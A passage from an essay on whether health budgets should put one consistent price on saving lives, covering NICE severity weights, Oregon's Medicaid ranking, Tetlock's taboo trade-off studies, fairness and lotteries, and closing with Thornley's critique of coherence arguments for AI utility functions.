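|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 | 25,000 to 35,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 | 30,000 to 42,000 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 | 42,500 to 59,500 |

Suppose a disease reduces a young woman's remaining QALYs from 24 to 5. Her absolute shortfall is 19, so her treatment gets a weight of 1.7, although her proportional shortfall is only 79 per cent. An 80-year-old man with six QALYs left could never reach an absolute shortfall of 12. If an illness leaves him with half a QALY, his proportional shortfall is 92 per cent, and his treatment gets a weight of 1.2. NICE therefore values one QALY for her as much as about 1.4 QALYs for him. Although the rule doesn't mention age, it implies relative values for these two patients, just as Robert's spending does for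 children and old people.

The weights replaced a rule that favoured treatments for people near the end of life, most of whom had cancer. NICE designed the new system to displace no more care than the old one, so both the budget and public opinion influenced the weights. NICE says that the public values treatment for severe disease more highly, but that it needs more research on how much more.

The theorem about weights requires Robert to apply the same values to everyone his money could help. NICE applies its weights to the patients who would receive a new medicine, but not to those who would lose care to pay for it, some of whom may be just as ill. Even if none of them are, a weight of 1.7 doesn't explain the whole gap between the threshold and the marginal cost. If the NHS can produce ordinary QALYs at £15,000 each, a QALY that counts for 1.7 is worth buying at up to £25,500, but NICE's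 threshold for it is at least £42,500.

The threshold for ultra-rare diseases is harder to interpret as a relative value. It is four times the standard threshold at the bottom of the range and more than eight times at the top. NICE says it is higher because developing medicines and gathering evidence are difficult when very few people have a disease. On that view, the extra money is an incentive to drug companies, and doesn't mean that a year of life is worth more to someone whose disease is rare. But paying for these medicines takes care away from other patients, who lose just as much whatever the reason for the higher threshold.

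### Five hundred ways to save a life

NICE examines only a small part of what a country does to keep its people alive. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues tried to cover the rest for the United States. They collected published estimates for 587 interventions, from vaccines and seat belts to limits on industrial chemicals, and adjusted them where they could to a common definition of cost per year of life saved. The life years were not adjusted for quality.

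| Type of intervention | Median cost per life year (1993 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 | $42,000 |

Some interventions saved more money than they cost. At the other extreme, one cost $99 billion per life year.

Estimates like these don't show what anyone spends, because a country may never adopt an intervention that has been studied. In 1996 Tengs and John Graham gathered data on the costs and actual use of 185 interventions. They estimated that the United States spent about $21 billion a year on them and prevented about 57,000 early deaths. Moving the same money to the interventions that saved the most lives per dollar could have prevented about 60,000 more. Robert's hospital would be in much the same position if he made choices like buying the transplant and refusing the dialysis machine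 throughout his list.

Politicians and commentators used the 60,000 deaths as an argument against environmental regulation. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman replied that the government had never introduced most of the environmental measures in the data. A country can't save lives by moving money out of a programme it doesn't fund, so most of the possible gain had to come from elsewhere, including wider use of cheap medical care.

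Newer collections show a similar spread. *Are low and middle-income countries prioritising high-value healthcare interventions?* covers ten years of studies from poorer countries. They measure health in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, and averting one DALY is roughly equivalent to gaining one QALY. Of the 3,300 estimates, about two thirds are for interventions that save money or cost no more than $1,000 per DALY, while 218 are for interventions that cost more than $10,000, and another 86 are for ones that cost more than the alternative and do no more good. Cross and colleagues list ways to prevent heart disease in Britain. Exercise programmes, such as walking groups, cost between £495 and £2,754 per QALY, and most programmes that help people stop smoking save money. At the top of its new range, NICE would accept a medicine that costs at least 12 times as much per QALY as any of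 the exercise programmes.

A wide spread doesn't prove waste, because these are mostly average costs and Robert's rule depends on the cost of saving the next life. In 1975 Duncan Neuhauser and Ann Lewicki examined a recommendation by doctors to test each patient's stool six times for signs of bowel cancer. Across all six tests, the average cost per cancer found was $2,451. But the first few tests found almost all the cancers, and the sixth cost about $47 million for each additional one. Walking groups might likewise be good value for the first million people and poor value for the last million, who don't want to walk. If the NHS already funded them for everyone who would benefit, their low average cost would be a sign of good spending.

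The money also comes from different places. A factory's owners and customers pay most of the cost of a limit on its emissions, and no administrator can take that money and spend it on vaccines. Congress could relax the limit and raise taxes to pay for vaccines, but then the charge of inconsistency applies to Congress, which has many aims besides saving lives. Limits on pollution also protect rivers and prevent illnesses that don't kill, and a cost per life year leaves out both benefits. It is much safer to infer waste from unequal costs per life year within a single health budget, where one authority controls the money and most of the benefit is health.

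### Dialysis and transplants

The real costs of the treatments in Robert's example don't support its ranking. His dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people, but the machine is a small part of the cost of dialysis, which patients need several times a week for life or until they get a transplant. In 2009 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in Britain, put the cost at £30,800 per patient per year. Keeping three people alive for ten years would cost more than £900,000.

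For many of these patients, a kidney transplant is better and cheaper. The same organisation put the cost of the operation at £17,000, with another £5,000 a year for drugs to stop the body rejecting the new kidney. Over ten years that comes to £67,000, compared with £308,000 for dialysis. Each transplant that lasts ten years therefore saves £241,000, which could pay for other patients' care.

American results are similar, although they depend on the donor. In 2018, David Axelrod and colleagues published a simulation of ten years of treatment. Patients on dialysis gained about four QALYs, at an average cost of $72,476 per QALY. Patients with a transplant gained between 5.2 and 6.3. With a well-matched kidney from a living donor, each QALY cost $39,939, and the whole course of treatment cost less than dialysis. With a poorly matched kidney, each QALY cost $80,486 on average. That transplant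 costs more than dialysis, but the researchers still judged it cost-effective because the extra health was worth the extra money.

If Robert had a kidney patient who could receive a well-matched organ, he should pay for the transplant whatever his price per life, because it would save him money. Hospitals can't give every kidney patient a transplant because there are too few kidneys. Kidneys therefore have their own shadow price, as in Everett's version of the theorem, and that price can be high even when the operation saves money.

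Johnny needs a liver, and people whose livers fail have no equivalent of long-term dialysis. In a 2003 study, Louise Longworth and colleagues followed adults in England and Wales for 27 months after they joined the waiting list. Compared with care without a transplant, the programme cost £21,000 to £48,000 per QALY, depending on the disease, in 1999 prices. Most of the expense came early, while survivors could expect to benefit for many years, so a longer study would probably have found a lower cost per QALY. Johnny's transplant is poor value because Yudkowsky invented a $1,000,000 price for it and a competing dialysis machine that saved three lives.

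### Oregon's list

In 1987 Oregon faced a decision very close to Robert's. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans, had been paying for heart, liver, pancreas and bone marrow transplants. Legislators expected about 30 patients to need one over the next two years. For the same money, the state could provide basic care to about 1,500 people who had no coverage. Oregon stopped paying for these transplants but continued to pay for kidney and cornea transplants.

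Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, needed a bone-marrow transplant. He died in December while his family was still trying to raise the $100,000 for it. Television stations across the country covered the story, and some legislators tried to restore the funding. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate, opposed them. He argued that the state was already rationing care by leaving poor people uninsured, and that whenever legislators paid for one thing, they should admit what they were giving up.

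Kitzhaber's answer was a 1989 law meant to cover everyone below the poverty line. A commission would rank all medical services, and the legislature would decide how much to spend. Medicaid would then pay for services from the top of the list down until the money ran out. On paper, this applied the critical-ratio rule to a whole state instead of Robert's hospital.

In 1990 the commission published a draft ranking of about 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment, based on the cost of each divided by the size and duration of its benefit. The results appalled people. Capping a tooth ranked just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the mother, and splints for a painful jaw ranked just above removing an inflamed appendix.

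The physician David Hadorn explained in 1991 how this happened. A cap cost about $38 and gave a small benefit for four years, while the surgery cost about $4,000 and gave a very large benefit for 48 years. The cost per unit of benefit was roughly the same, so under the formula, one operation was equal to about 105 capped teeth. Some of the data were also crude or wrong.

Part of the outrage came from misunderstanding the list, which ranked treatments by cost per unit of benefit to show what to buy first. A cheap treatment can rank near the top even if its benefit is small. If the money covered both teeth and ectopic pregnancies, their order would make no difference to any patient. But somebody would have to decide where on the list coverage stopped, and most people didn't accept that enough capped teeth could justify leaving a woman to die. Hadorn thought the formula conflicted with a sense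 of duty to rescue people in immediate danger.

The commission abandoned the formula. It sorted services into 17 categories and put treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery first. Within each category, it ranked services mainly by benefit, then moved items by hand where the order still looked wrong. Cost played only a small part. The 1991 list had 709 items, and the legislature voted to fund the first 587.

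In 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan. It objected that the commission had measured benefit with a quality-of-life survey whose answers might undervalue the lives of disabled people, which would violate a new law against discrimination. Oregon removed the survey results and revised the list again. The plan began in February 1994 and covered many of the transplants that the state had stopped funding in 1987.

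In 1996, Tengs, Weinstein and others compared Oregon's final ranking with cost-effectiveness estimates and found little relationship between them. The state still used a single list and funded services down to a line set by its budget, but it no longer ranked them by the cost of the health they produced. The line was also hard to move, because Oregon needed federal permission to cut services from the bottom of the list. In 2022 the state agreed with the federal government to phase the list out by 2027.

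## Is it a mistake to refuse a single price?

Oregon gave up its formula because people couldn't accept the results. Many people object before seeing any results, because they think it is wrong to compare a life with a sum of money at all. Whether they are making a mistake depends on what they want besides saving lives, and on whether they pursue it consistently.

### Anger at the administrator

Tetlock and colleagues gave each of 228 participants one of eight versions of Robert's decision. In four, he chooses between saving Johnny and spending $1,000,000 on other hospital needs. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. In the other four, he has one liver and two boys who need it, Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. This is a tragic trade-off because both options involve a sacred value. The versions also differ in whether Robert decides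 quickly or after long thought, and in whether he saves Johnny.

Participants rated the decision and their feelings about it on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers combined six of the ratings, including how immoral, unfair and disgusting the decision seemed, into an outrage score.

| What Robert does | Outrage if he decides quickly | Outrage if he decides after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Spends the money on the hospital instead of Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
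| Saves Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Saves the other boy instead of Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Saves Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |

Participants were angrier at Robert if he thought for a long time when weighing a life against money, but less angry if he did so when weighing one life against another. The researchers explain that a man who has to think hard about the dollar value of a child's life already looks suspect, while a man who agonises over two children shows that he takes both seriously. Participants were also most willing to dismiss Robert, punish him or end a friendship with him if he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital. Participants who read about the choice between a life and money were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, which the researchers interpret as a way of cleansing themselves after thinking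 about something forbidden.

Subjects were angrier at Robert when he considered the question for longer, but his decision mattered more. When he saved Johnny at once, their outrage was close to the bottom of the scale, and when he saved Johnny after long thought, it was still below the midpoint. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is therefore only partly right when it says that most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question.

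The reaction also depends on politics. In another experiment in the same paper, student activists judged whether people should be free to buy and sell things like organs, votes and the right to adopt a child. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged by the idea, but the libertarians, of whom there were only 12, hardly minded.

Later studies suggest that a sacred value can make a decision easier. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner compared taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs in two experiments and found that the perceived difficulty of a choice followed a different pattern from the distress it caused. They argue that people who hold a value sacred refuse to trade it for anything else, so they don't have to weigh the options.

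The anger can also fade when somebody describes the choice differently. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often accept a taboo trade-off once it is presented as routine or tragic. *From the Commercial to the Communal* (McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock, 2012) studied how people respond to churches and drug companies that behave like ordinary businesses. Explanations that appealed to the good of the community reduced distress, especially when people needed the product, but worked less well on people who were alert to attempts to persuade them.

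Describing the choice as life against life, rather than money against life, is more accurate if the hospital would otherwise spend the money on saving other patients, but misleading if it would spend it on a new lobby. So if people object less after hearing the new description, that alone doesn't show whether they have been fooled or have understood the decision better.

### What the vignette leaves out

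Yudkowsky remarks that better equipment also saves lives, "or at least one hopes so". He is probably right about real hospitals, but this is his own addition to the vignette, which doesn't mention better equipment or higher salaries saving anybody. A participant who took the story as written could have pictured a choice between saving a child and buying newer machines or paying staff more. Such a person could be furious with Robert and still want every dollar to save as many lives as possible.

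The experiment doesn't show that people reject efficient life-saving, because none of its eight versions had Robert let Johnny die to save three dialysis patients. The closest comparison suggests that many would accept it. When Robert let Johnny die after long thought, outrage was 5.71 if he did it for the hospital's general needs and 3.33 if he did it to save another boy.

Participants may have known that hospital equipment saves lives, but the hospital-budget argument depends on how many it would save, and the vignette doesn't give that number. Robert should refuse the transplant if the other spending would save three people, but he should pay for it if that spending would save only half a person on average. In the second case, participants who were angry at his refusal would have reached the same conclusion as an economist.

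People may also object to a price because they think of it as compensation. Broome's *Trying to value a life* describes a test that values a person's loss at the smallest payment he would regard as making up for it. Most people wouldn't accept any sum in return for certain death, so by this test a life has no finite price. Robert's price measures opportunity cost instead. Someone can consistently believe that no amount could compensate Johnny's parents and still refuse to fund a project that costs $1,000,000 per life saved when others cost $500,000 per life.

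### Equal access

The survey about colon cancer avoids the problem of the missing premise, because both options save lives. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints* (Ubel, DeKay and colleagues, 1996), about half of the respondents preferred a cheap test for everyone, which would prevent 1,000 deaths, to a better test for half the population, which would prevent 1,100. Most of them gave fairness as their reason. Fewer said that testing only half the population would be politically impossible, or that 100 lives was too small a gain to justify it.

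Doctors answer in much the same way. For *Attitudes on cost-effectiveness and equity*, Li, Wong and colleagues asked medical staff and students at three institutions in the Boston area the same question, and 881 replied, 44 per cent of those contacted. Among the students, 36 per cent favoured the cheap test for everyone, as did 44 per cent of the doctors in training and 53 per cent of the practising doctors. In an earlier Swiss survey that they cite, only 26 per cent of doctors chose the test that would save more lives.

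Their preference could be consistent if they value something that the cheap test provides and the better one doesn't. An obvious candidate is coverage, the share of the population that gets a test. In *Outside the operating room*, Ubel describes a follow-up that lets us check. He and his colleagues gave separate groups different versions of the question, and in each version the better test saves 100 more lives.

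| Share offered the cheap test | Share offered the better test | Lives gained per percentage point of coverage given up | Respondents who chose the cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 56% |
| 90% | 40% | 2 | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 4 | 28% |

Anyone who valued each percentage point of coverage equally would give the same answer to the first two versions, because both offer two lives per point. Yet support for the cheap test fell by half when it could no longer reach everybody. Many respondents apparently cared about coverage only if it could include everyone. That can also be a consistent aim, because a programme either includes everyone or it doesn't, and a person may think that including everyone is worth more than 100 lives.

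Another of Ubel's experiments is harder to reconcile with any aim. He asked people the original question, and 60 per cent chose the cheap test. He then told them that the number of people eligible had doubled, so that the cheap test could reach only half of them and the better test a quarter. Only 28 per cent of a fresh group had chosen the cheap test in this version, which is the last in the table. But the people who had answered the original question first hardly changed their minds, and 60 per cent still chose it. Both groups had the same options, so a difference in what they valued about the results can't explain the gap.

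People also look for ways to avoid choosing. Ubel asked people how to divide money between a treatment that helps severely ill patients a little and one that helps moderately ill patients a lot. When they had only two options, 60 per cent gave most of the money to the treatment for moderately ill patients. When he added the option of an equal split, 75 per cent took it. If benefits are proportional to spending, an equal split makes sense only for someone who values the two benefits in exact proportion to their costs, which is unlikely to be true of three quarters of the respondents.

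Baron and Ubel (2001), in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, suggest another reason people object to rankings like Oregon's: when a ranking depends on both cost and benefit, people attend mainly to benefit. They call this the prominence effect.

Ubel concludes that many of the moral values people express in surveys are fragile, and that cost-effectiveness is the most ethical way to set limits. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that survey answers are a poor guide to what people would think after reflection, but someone who had reflected could still believe that a public programme should leave nobody out.

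Such a person would have to distinguish equal treatment from equal chances. Suppose that a million people are eligible for screening and that a lottery decides who gets the better test. Each person then has 1,100 chances in a million of being saved by it, compared with 1,000 in a million if everyone gets the cheap test. Before the draw, the lottery treats everyone alike and gives everyone better odds. Afterwards, half of the population has had a good test and the other half has had none. Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Challenging the Pareto Principle in Risky Social Situations*, study this kind of conflict, in which an outsider may want to block a gamble that everyone involved prefers because it will leave them unequal. (The original survey question didn't mention a lottery, and some of the respondents in Boston worried about how anyone could choose the lucky half fairly.)

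### Equal chances

Some philosophers defend lotteries even where they save fewer people. In 1977 John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin. He argued that no one suffers the combined loss of five deaths. Each of the five stands to lose his own life, as does the sixth person, so Taurek would give each an even chance.

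If we count lives saved, the coin toss is wasteful, because it saves three people on average when Taurek could save five for certain. But he doesn't accept that the number of lives saved is the good at stake. If we instead treat each person's chance of survival as a separate good, the coin toss isn't dominated, because saving the five would reduce the other person's chance from a half to zero.

Tossing a coin looks worse if people have to choose the rule in advance. Suppose the six know that one of them will need the whole dose, but not which one. A coin toss gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of survival, while a rule of saving the larger number gives each of them 83 per cent, so all six should prefer the second rule. Taurek can answer that the man who turns out to need the whole dose never agreed to this. However, he accepted that a jointly funded rescue service may be different, because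 everyone who pays for it could have reason to want a policy of saving as many as possible. A hospital funded by taxes or insurance premiums is much more like that rescue service than like a stranger who happens to own a drug.

Lotteries are easier to defend when either choice would save the same number of people, as when one liver could save either of two boys. The economist Peter Diamond, replying to Harsanyi in 1967, defended a coin toss in a similar case because it gives both people a fair chance, although preferring it violates the independence axiom. Broome later argued that fairness requires meeting people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that when two people have equal claims to something indivisible, an equal chance is the closest they can get to an equal share.

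The philosopher Frances Kamm goes further in an example that Cohen recounts in *Rationing, Irrelevant Utilities, and Inter vs. Intrapersonal distribution*. Two people, A and B, are dying, and there is only enough serum for one. A needs slightly less of it, so saving A would leave enough to cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks it would be unjust to choose A for that reason, and that we should ignore the sore throat and hold a lottery between A and B. Even a million sore throats wouldn't change her view, although saving the third person's leg would.

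No set of positive weights on lives and sore throats fits Kamm's preference for a lottery between A and B. Choosing A saves one life and cures one sore throat, while the lottery saves one life and cures half a sore throat on average, so any positive weight on sore throats favors choosing A. Her view makes sense only if B's chance of survival is a good in its own right that minor benefits to other people can't outweigh.

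Broome objected that health services provide minor benefits all the time. The NHS hands out millions of painkillers for headaches, and because its budget is fixed, somebody dies who could have been saved with that money. The recent estimate for the NHS is £153,000 per death averted, so every £153 million it spends on minor complaints could have averted about 1,000 deaths. If minor benefits could never compete with a life, the NHS would have to stop treating headaches until it had done everything it could to prevent deaths.

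Cohen adds that a person might reasonably buy health insurance that covers painkillers for life but not an expensive transplant that could save her. If she may accept that trade-off for herself, it is harder to see why a health service can't accept it for everyone. But he notes that we may owe other people something different from what we would choose for ourselves.

### The rule of rescue

Johnny is an identifiable patient, but nobody knows which hundred patients the nurse training would save. In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" for the imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from death, even when the money could do more good elsewhere. Coby Howard's case made Oregon's legislators feel the same imperative. An administrator who accepts the rule might buy the transplant and refuse the dialysis machine without feeling that he had made a mistake.

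We can try to represent this with weights. Paying $1,000,000 for Johnny while refusing to save unidentified patients at about $33,333 each is consistent if an identified patient counts for at least 30 unidentified ones. But whether a patient is identified can change, since someone who is unidentified now may be in an intensive care bed by next week.

As a result, the weights can perversely favor letting children fall ill in order to rescue them. Suppose Robert has $600,000. He can spend $100,000 on a vaccine that will stop three unknown children from catching a fatal disease, or he can wait and cure them after they fall ill, for $200,000 each. If he vaccinates, he saves the three children and has $500,000 left, enough to save 15 more unidentified people at $33,333 each. That is 18 lives, for a score of 18. If he waits, he spends the whole $600,000 on three lives, but by then the children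 are identified and count for 30 each, so his score is 90.

Defenders of the rule of rescue don't want that, and they can avoid it by treating rescue as a duty that arises once a particular person is in danger, rather than as a good to produce in large numbers. Robert would then set aside enough money for the emergencies he expects and spend the rest to save as many lives as possible. He would buy the vaccine, because it prevents three emergencies and leaves him more money for everyone else. But he would still pay for Johnny's transplant, and he would have to admit that the $1,000,000 could have saved 30 people.

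### Fairness as one more good

Defenders of the hospital-budget argument usually reply that fairness and rescue are just additional goods. On this view, Robert has a price for them too, and the theorem about weights applies to the longer list.

The reply works well for equal access. Suppose Robert runs two screening programmes, each with its own budget. In the first, he chooses a test that can reach everyone over one that can reach only half the population but would save 100 more lives. In the second, he chooses a test for half the population because it would save 50 more lives than a test for everyone. The first decision implies that including everyone is worth at least 100 lives, and the second that it is worth at most 50. If he reversed both decisions, one programme would still include everyone and 50 more people would live. So an administrator who cares about fairness can waste lives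 through inconsistency just as easily as one who doesn't.

In *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, Slejko, Ricci and colleagues asked American adults to choose between greater total health and a smaller health gap between more and less advantaged groups. They used the answers to estimate a single number for how strongly the public dislikes such gaps. Analysts can use this number to weight health gains by who receives them.

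An administrator may also regard fairness as a limit on what he is allowed to do, with no rate at which he would trade it for lives. *Efficiency, equity, and budgetary policies* (Epstein, Chalabi and colleagues, 2007) treats each fairness requirement as a constraint that reduces health by a measurable amount, as in the earlier study of diabetes and lymphoma. Robert can then learn how much health he is giving up for fairness without having to say what fairness is worth. The rest of the argument still applies to the plans that his principles permit, unless those principles make his projects indivisible, for example by requiring that everyone or no one get a treatment.

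Others would leave fairness out of the calculation and consider it afterwards. In 1996 an expert panel for the US Public Health Service recommended that officials should use cost-effectiveness analysis to inform their decisions, but not as the sole basis for them. An appendix to a National Academies report supports this but points out that the recommendation alone gives officials little help with the moral questions it leaves to them.

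### When the argument becomes empty

If Robert may add goods to the list, someone has to decide which additions to allow. Otherwise he could defend any plan, however wasteful, by saying that he values carrying out exactly that plan more than any number of lives, and the theorem would place no constraint on his choices.

Alice's trades show the same problem in reverse, since they make sense if she dislikes fruit. Before we accuse someone of waste, we need evidence of what they want that doesn't come from the trades themselves.

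Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. A patient who dies after losing a fair lottery was treated fairly, while a patient who dies because the administrator disliked him was not, so we may count those as different outcomes. But we may not distinguish a death on a Tuesday from a death on a Wednesday just to make an odd set of choices consistent. This restriction keeps the argument from being empty, but it also makes the argument less neutral, because we now need a view about which preferences are rational before we can say that someone's choices are wasteful.

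Robert's preference for a coin toss between the two boys is consistent once fairness is included. It also gives him no reason to toss again if Johnny loses, because Johnny has already had his fair chance.

Yudkowsky considers a similar defence of people who prefer a certain million dollars to a very good chance of five million. They might say they value the feeling of certainty. He concedes that valuing a feeling isn't mathematically improper, although he thinks it doesn't fit the formalism of expected utility. He worries that people who say this are treating a minute of comfort as more important than what they are deciding about. That may be harmless when someone is buying a stuffed animal, but is much harder to defend when lives are at stake.

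The same criticism applies to an administrator who refuses to compare costs because the comparison makes him uncomfortable. If three patients die because he refuses, he is putting his own comfort above their lives. The criticism doesn't apply to an administrator who holds a lottery because both boys have a claim to the liver, since his reason concerds the patients and not his own feelings. We can ask him whether he would give other patients with equal claims the same chance. If he would hold lotteries only when he disliked the likely winner, fairness wouldn't explain his choices.

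### Equal value of life

None of the objections so far challenges the assumption that Robert shouldn't choose a plan if another is better by every standard he accepts. But one widely held moral principle conflicts with a version of this assumption.

Under the principle of equal value of life, a given extension of life is worth the same whoever receives it. But if a disability reduces someone's quality of life to 0.5, ten more years of her life count as only five QALYs, so a health service that maximises QALYs will pay less to keep her alive. Many people find this discriminatory. The US Inflation Reduction Act forbids the Medicare agency from using evidence in drug price negotiations in a way that treats extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people as less valuable than extending the lives of others.

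In *Equal Value of Life and the Pareto Principle*, Hasman and Østerdal (2004) prove under mild assumptions that the principle of equal value of life conflicts with the weak Pareto principle. Under the weak Pareto principle, one option is better for society than another if every person prefers it. The goods here are how well each person's life goes, as that person judges it, rather than the numbers of people saved, as in the hospital-budget argument.

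An example with two people shows how the conflict arises. Suppose Ann values two years in poor health the same as one year in full health.

| Option | Ann | Ben | How society must rank it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years in full health | 12 years in full health | |
| 2 | 4 years in full health | 20 years in full health | Equal to option 1 |
| 3 | 10 years in poor health | 21 years in full health | Better than option 2 |
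| 4 | 20 years in poor health | 11 years in full health | Equal to option 3 |
| 5 | 11½ years in full health | 11½ years in full health | Better than option 4 |

Options 1 and 2 differ only in who gets eight of the years, so equal value of life makes them equally good. Ann and Ben both prefer option 3 to option 2, so option 3 is better by the Pareto principle. Options 3 and 4 differ only in who gets ten of the years, so they are also equally good, even though Ann would live hers in poor health. Both people prefer option 5 to option 4. Together, these steps require society to rank option 5 above option 1. But everyone would prefer the 12 years in full health under option 1 to the 11½ under option 5.

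Hasman and Østerdal also prove that a weaker principle, which lets the value of an extension depend on age, conflicts with the Pareto principle in the same way. But they point out that one can keep both principles by relaxing the requirement that society's ranking be transitive. In the example, society could then regard options 1 and 2 as equally good, and option 3 as better than option 2, without having to rank option 3 above option 1. However, an official willing to make any change that society regarded as equal or better could go from option 1 to option 5 one step at a time and leave both people worse off, much like the man who paid to trade pizzas until he was back where he started.

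Another reply is to give up the Pareto principle. Ann's willingness to trade years for health is a good reason to let her choose between treatments for herself. It doesn't follow that a hospital may use that willingness against her when deciding whether she or Ben should live longer. Someone who thinks people are equally entitled to go on living, however healthy they are, can accept that a society that respects this entitlement will sometimes choose what nobody prefers. That is a serious drawback, but a person could accept it while fully understanding the arithmetic, so accepting it isn't a sign of confusion.

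A third way out is to ignore quality of life. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, cite a proof by Juan Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal that the strong form of the principle, together with standard axioms, leads to maximising only life expectancy. Robert could then have one consistent price per year of life, but he would never pay for a hip replacement that relieved pain without prolonging life. If the principle covers only people with the same quality of life, health can count again, but that version would probably break the American law.

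Some analysts try to combine the principle with a value for health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses medicines, counts every added year as a full year, whatever the patient's health. It then adds any improvement in quality of life during the years the patient would have lived anyway. For treatments that don't extend life, it uses ordinary QALYs.

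Lakdawalla and Doctor show that this measure gives inconsistent results when the standard treatment changes. Suppose patients now live ten years at a quality of 0.5. One new drug extends this to 20 years at the same quality, and a later drug gives 20 years at a quality of 1. The first drug gets ten units for adding ten years, and the second gets ten for improving the quality of all 20, for a total of 20 units. If the second drug had arrived first, it would have got ten units for the added years and only five for improving the quality of the original ten, for a total of 15. At $100,000 per unit, a health system would value the same progress at $2 million per patient in two steps but $1.5 million in one. Ordinary QALYs give 15 units either way.

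They recommend a different method that accounts for how people feel about risks to their health. It doesn't always prevent discrimination. But under one common assumption about attitudes to risk, a permanent disability doesn't change the value of extending someone's life, because her greater willingness to pay for the extra years exactly offsets their lower quality.

The Pareto principle doesn't clearly favour a single price for health either. Garber and Phelps (1997) derive a cost-effectiveness cut-off from individuals' own preferences and find that it varies with age, sex, income and risk aversion. Suppose Ann would give up £40,000 of other spending for one more QALY and Ben would give up only £15,000. If they both pay for insurance that covers treatments costing up to £25,000 per QALY, Ann goes without care she would gladly have paid for, and Ben pays for care he values at less than its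 cost. Both would prefer policies with their own cut-offs. Garber and Phelps conclude that a single cut-off for a varied population is unlikely to be Pareto-optimal. Robert avoids this difficulty only because his budget is already fixed and he counts lives saved instead of asking his patients what they would prefer.

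## Must an agent that wastes nothing have a utility function?

Yudkowsky used Robert's budget to support a broader claim about advanced AI systems as well as administrators. According to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, if an agent does as well as it can at anything, we must be able to view its behaviour as consistent with some set of relative values for the things it wants. A very powerful AI might still waste something without people being able to detect it, but then it would look consistent to us.

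Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues for this, starting with circular preferences like those of the man who paid a penny to trade pizza slices in a circle. Training tends to remove such habits because they are wasteful and easy to spot. If training misses one, the programmers may correct it, or the AI may notice that it is losing money and change itself. Eventually the AI makes no mistakes that a person could predict.

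Perfect consistency takes too much computation, so the conclusion is about what people can predict. Suppose an AI hasn't thought of a lemma, B, that would help to prove a theorem, A. It may give A a lower probability than it later gives A and B together, even though A and B together can't be more likely than A alone.

Arbital also lists exceptions. Some inconsistencies may do an agent no harm, so nothing would remove them. Engineers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with huge computing power and preventing it from modifying itself. There could be an unknown decision theory that is better than expected utility. Yudkowsky gave a 75 per cent probability that any AI powerful enough to affect human survival will have gone through strong, general optimisation. But much of the debate has been about an earlier step, the claim that an agent without consistent values will sometimes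 lose something it wants.

### A hospital that won't choose a number

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejected that step in 2023. He examined the theorems that writers on AI safety usually cite, and concluded that none shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing a dominated option. Several don't involve losses. Arguments about losing bets constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences, and Wald's theorem assumes the ranking it would need to prove.

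Thornley challenges the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If her preferences are incomplete, there are some options she can't rank but doesn't consider equally good either. We can distinguish this from indifference by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two gifts of $10 will take whichever one we raise to $11. But if she can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she may still be unable to choose when we add a dollar to the egg.

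Suppose a hospital's board agrees that a child counts for at least two and at most five old people, but refuses to be more exact. It will accept any plan that is best under some weight in that range.

| Plan | Children saved | Old people saved | Score if a child counts for two old people | Score if a child counts for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| 2 | 13 | 30 | 56 | 95 |
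| 3 | 10 | 38 | 58 | 88 |

The board doesn't rank Plan 1 against Plan 2, because each has the higher score at one end of the range. It prefers Plan 1 to Plan 3, which saves two fewer old people and no more children. If it were indifferent between Plans 1 and 2, it would therefore prefer Plan 2 to Plan 3, but it doesn't rank those two either.

Philosophers call values incommensurable when no exact common scale can measure them. If the board holds that the lives of the young and the old are incommensurable, so that there is no exact weight to discover, it can still set priorities. In the earlier example with a children's ward, a cardiac ward and infection control, every weight from two to five supports the same plan, so the board would have nothing left to decide. With a range from one to five, it would have two main candidates, one saving 85 people and the other 65, and could choose between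 them by a vote or a public consultation.

The danger comes from a sequence of choices. Suppose the hospital is following Plan 1 and switches to Plan 2, giving up ten old people to save three more children. Later it switches to Plan 3, giving up three children to save eight more old people. Each decision is permissible by itself, but the hospital could have kept Plan 1, which saves as many children as Plan 3 and two more old people. No single weight fits both decisions, because the first makes sense only if a child counts for at least 3⅓ old people and the second only if a child counts for at most 2⅔.

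Thornley's solution is for the agent to remember which options it has turned down and never choose an option that is worse than one of them. The hospital turned down Plan 1 when it switched to Plan 2, and Plan 3 is worse than Plan 1, so the hospital must now refuse Plan 3. It can do this without acting against any preference, because it doesn't prefer Plan 3 to Plan 2.

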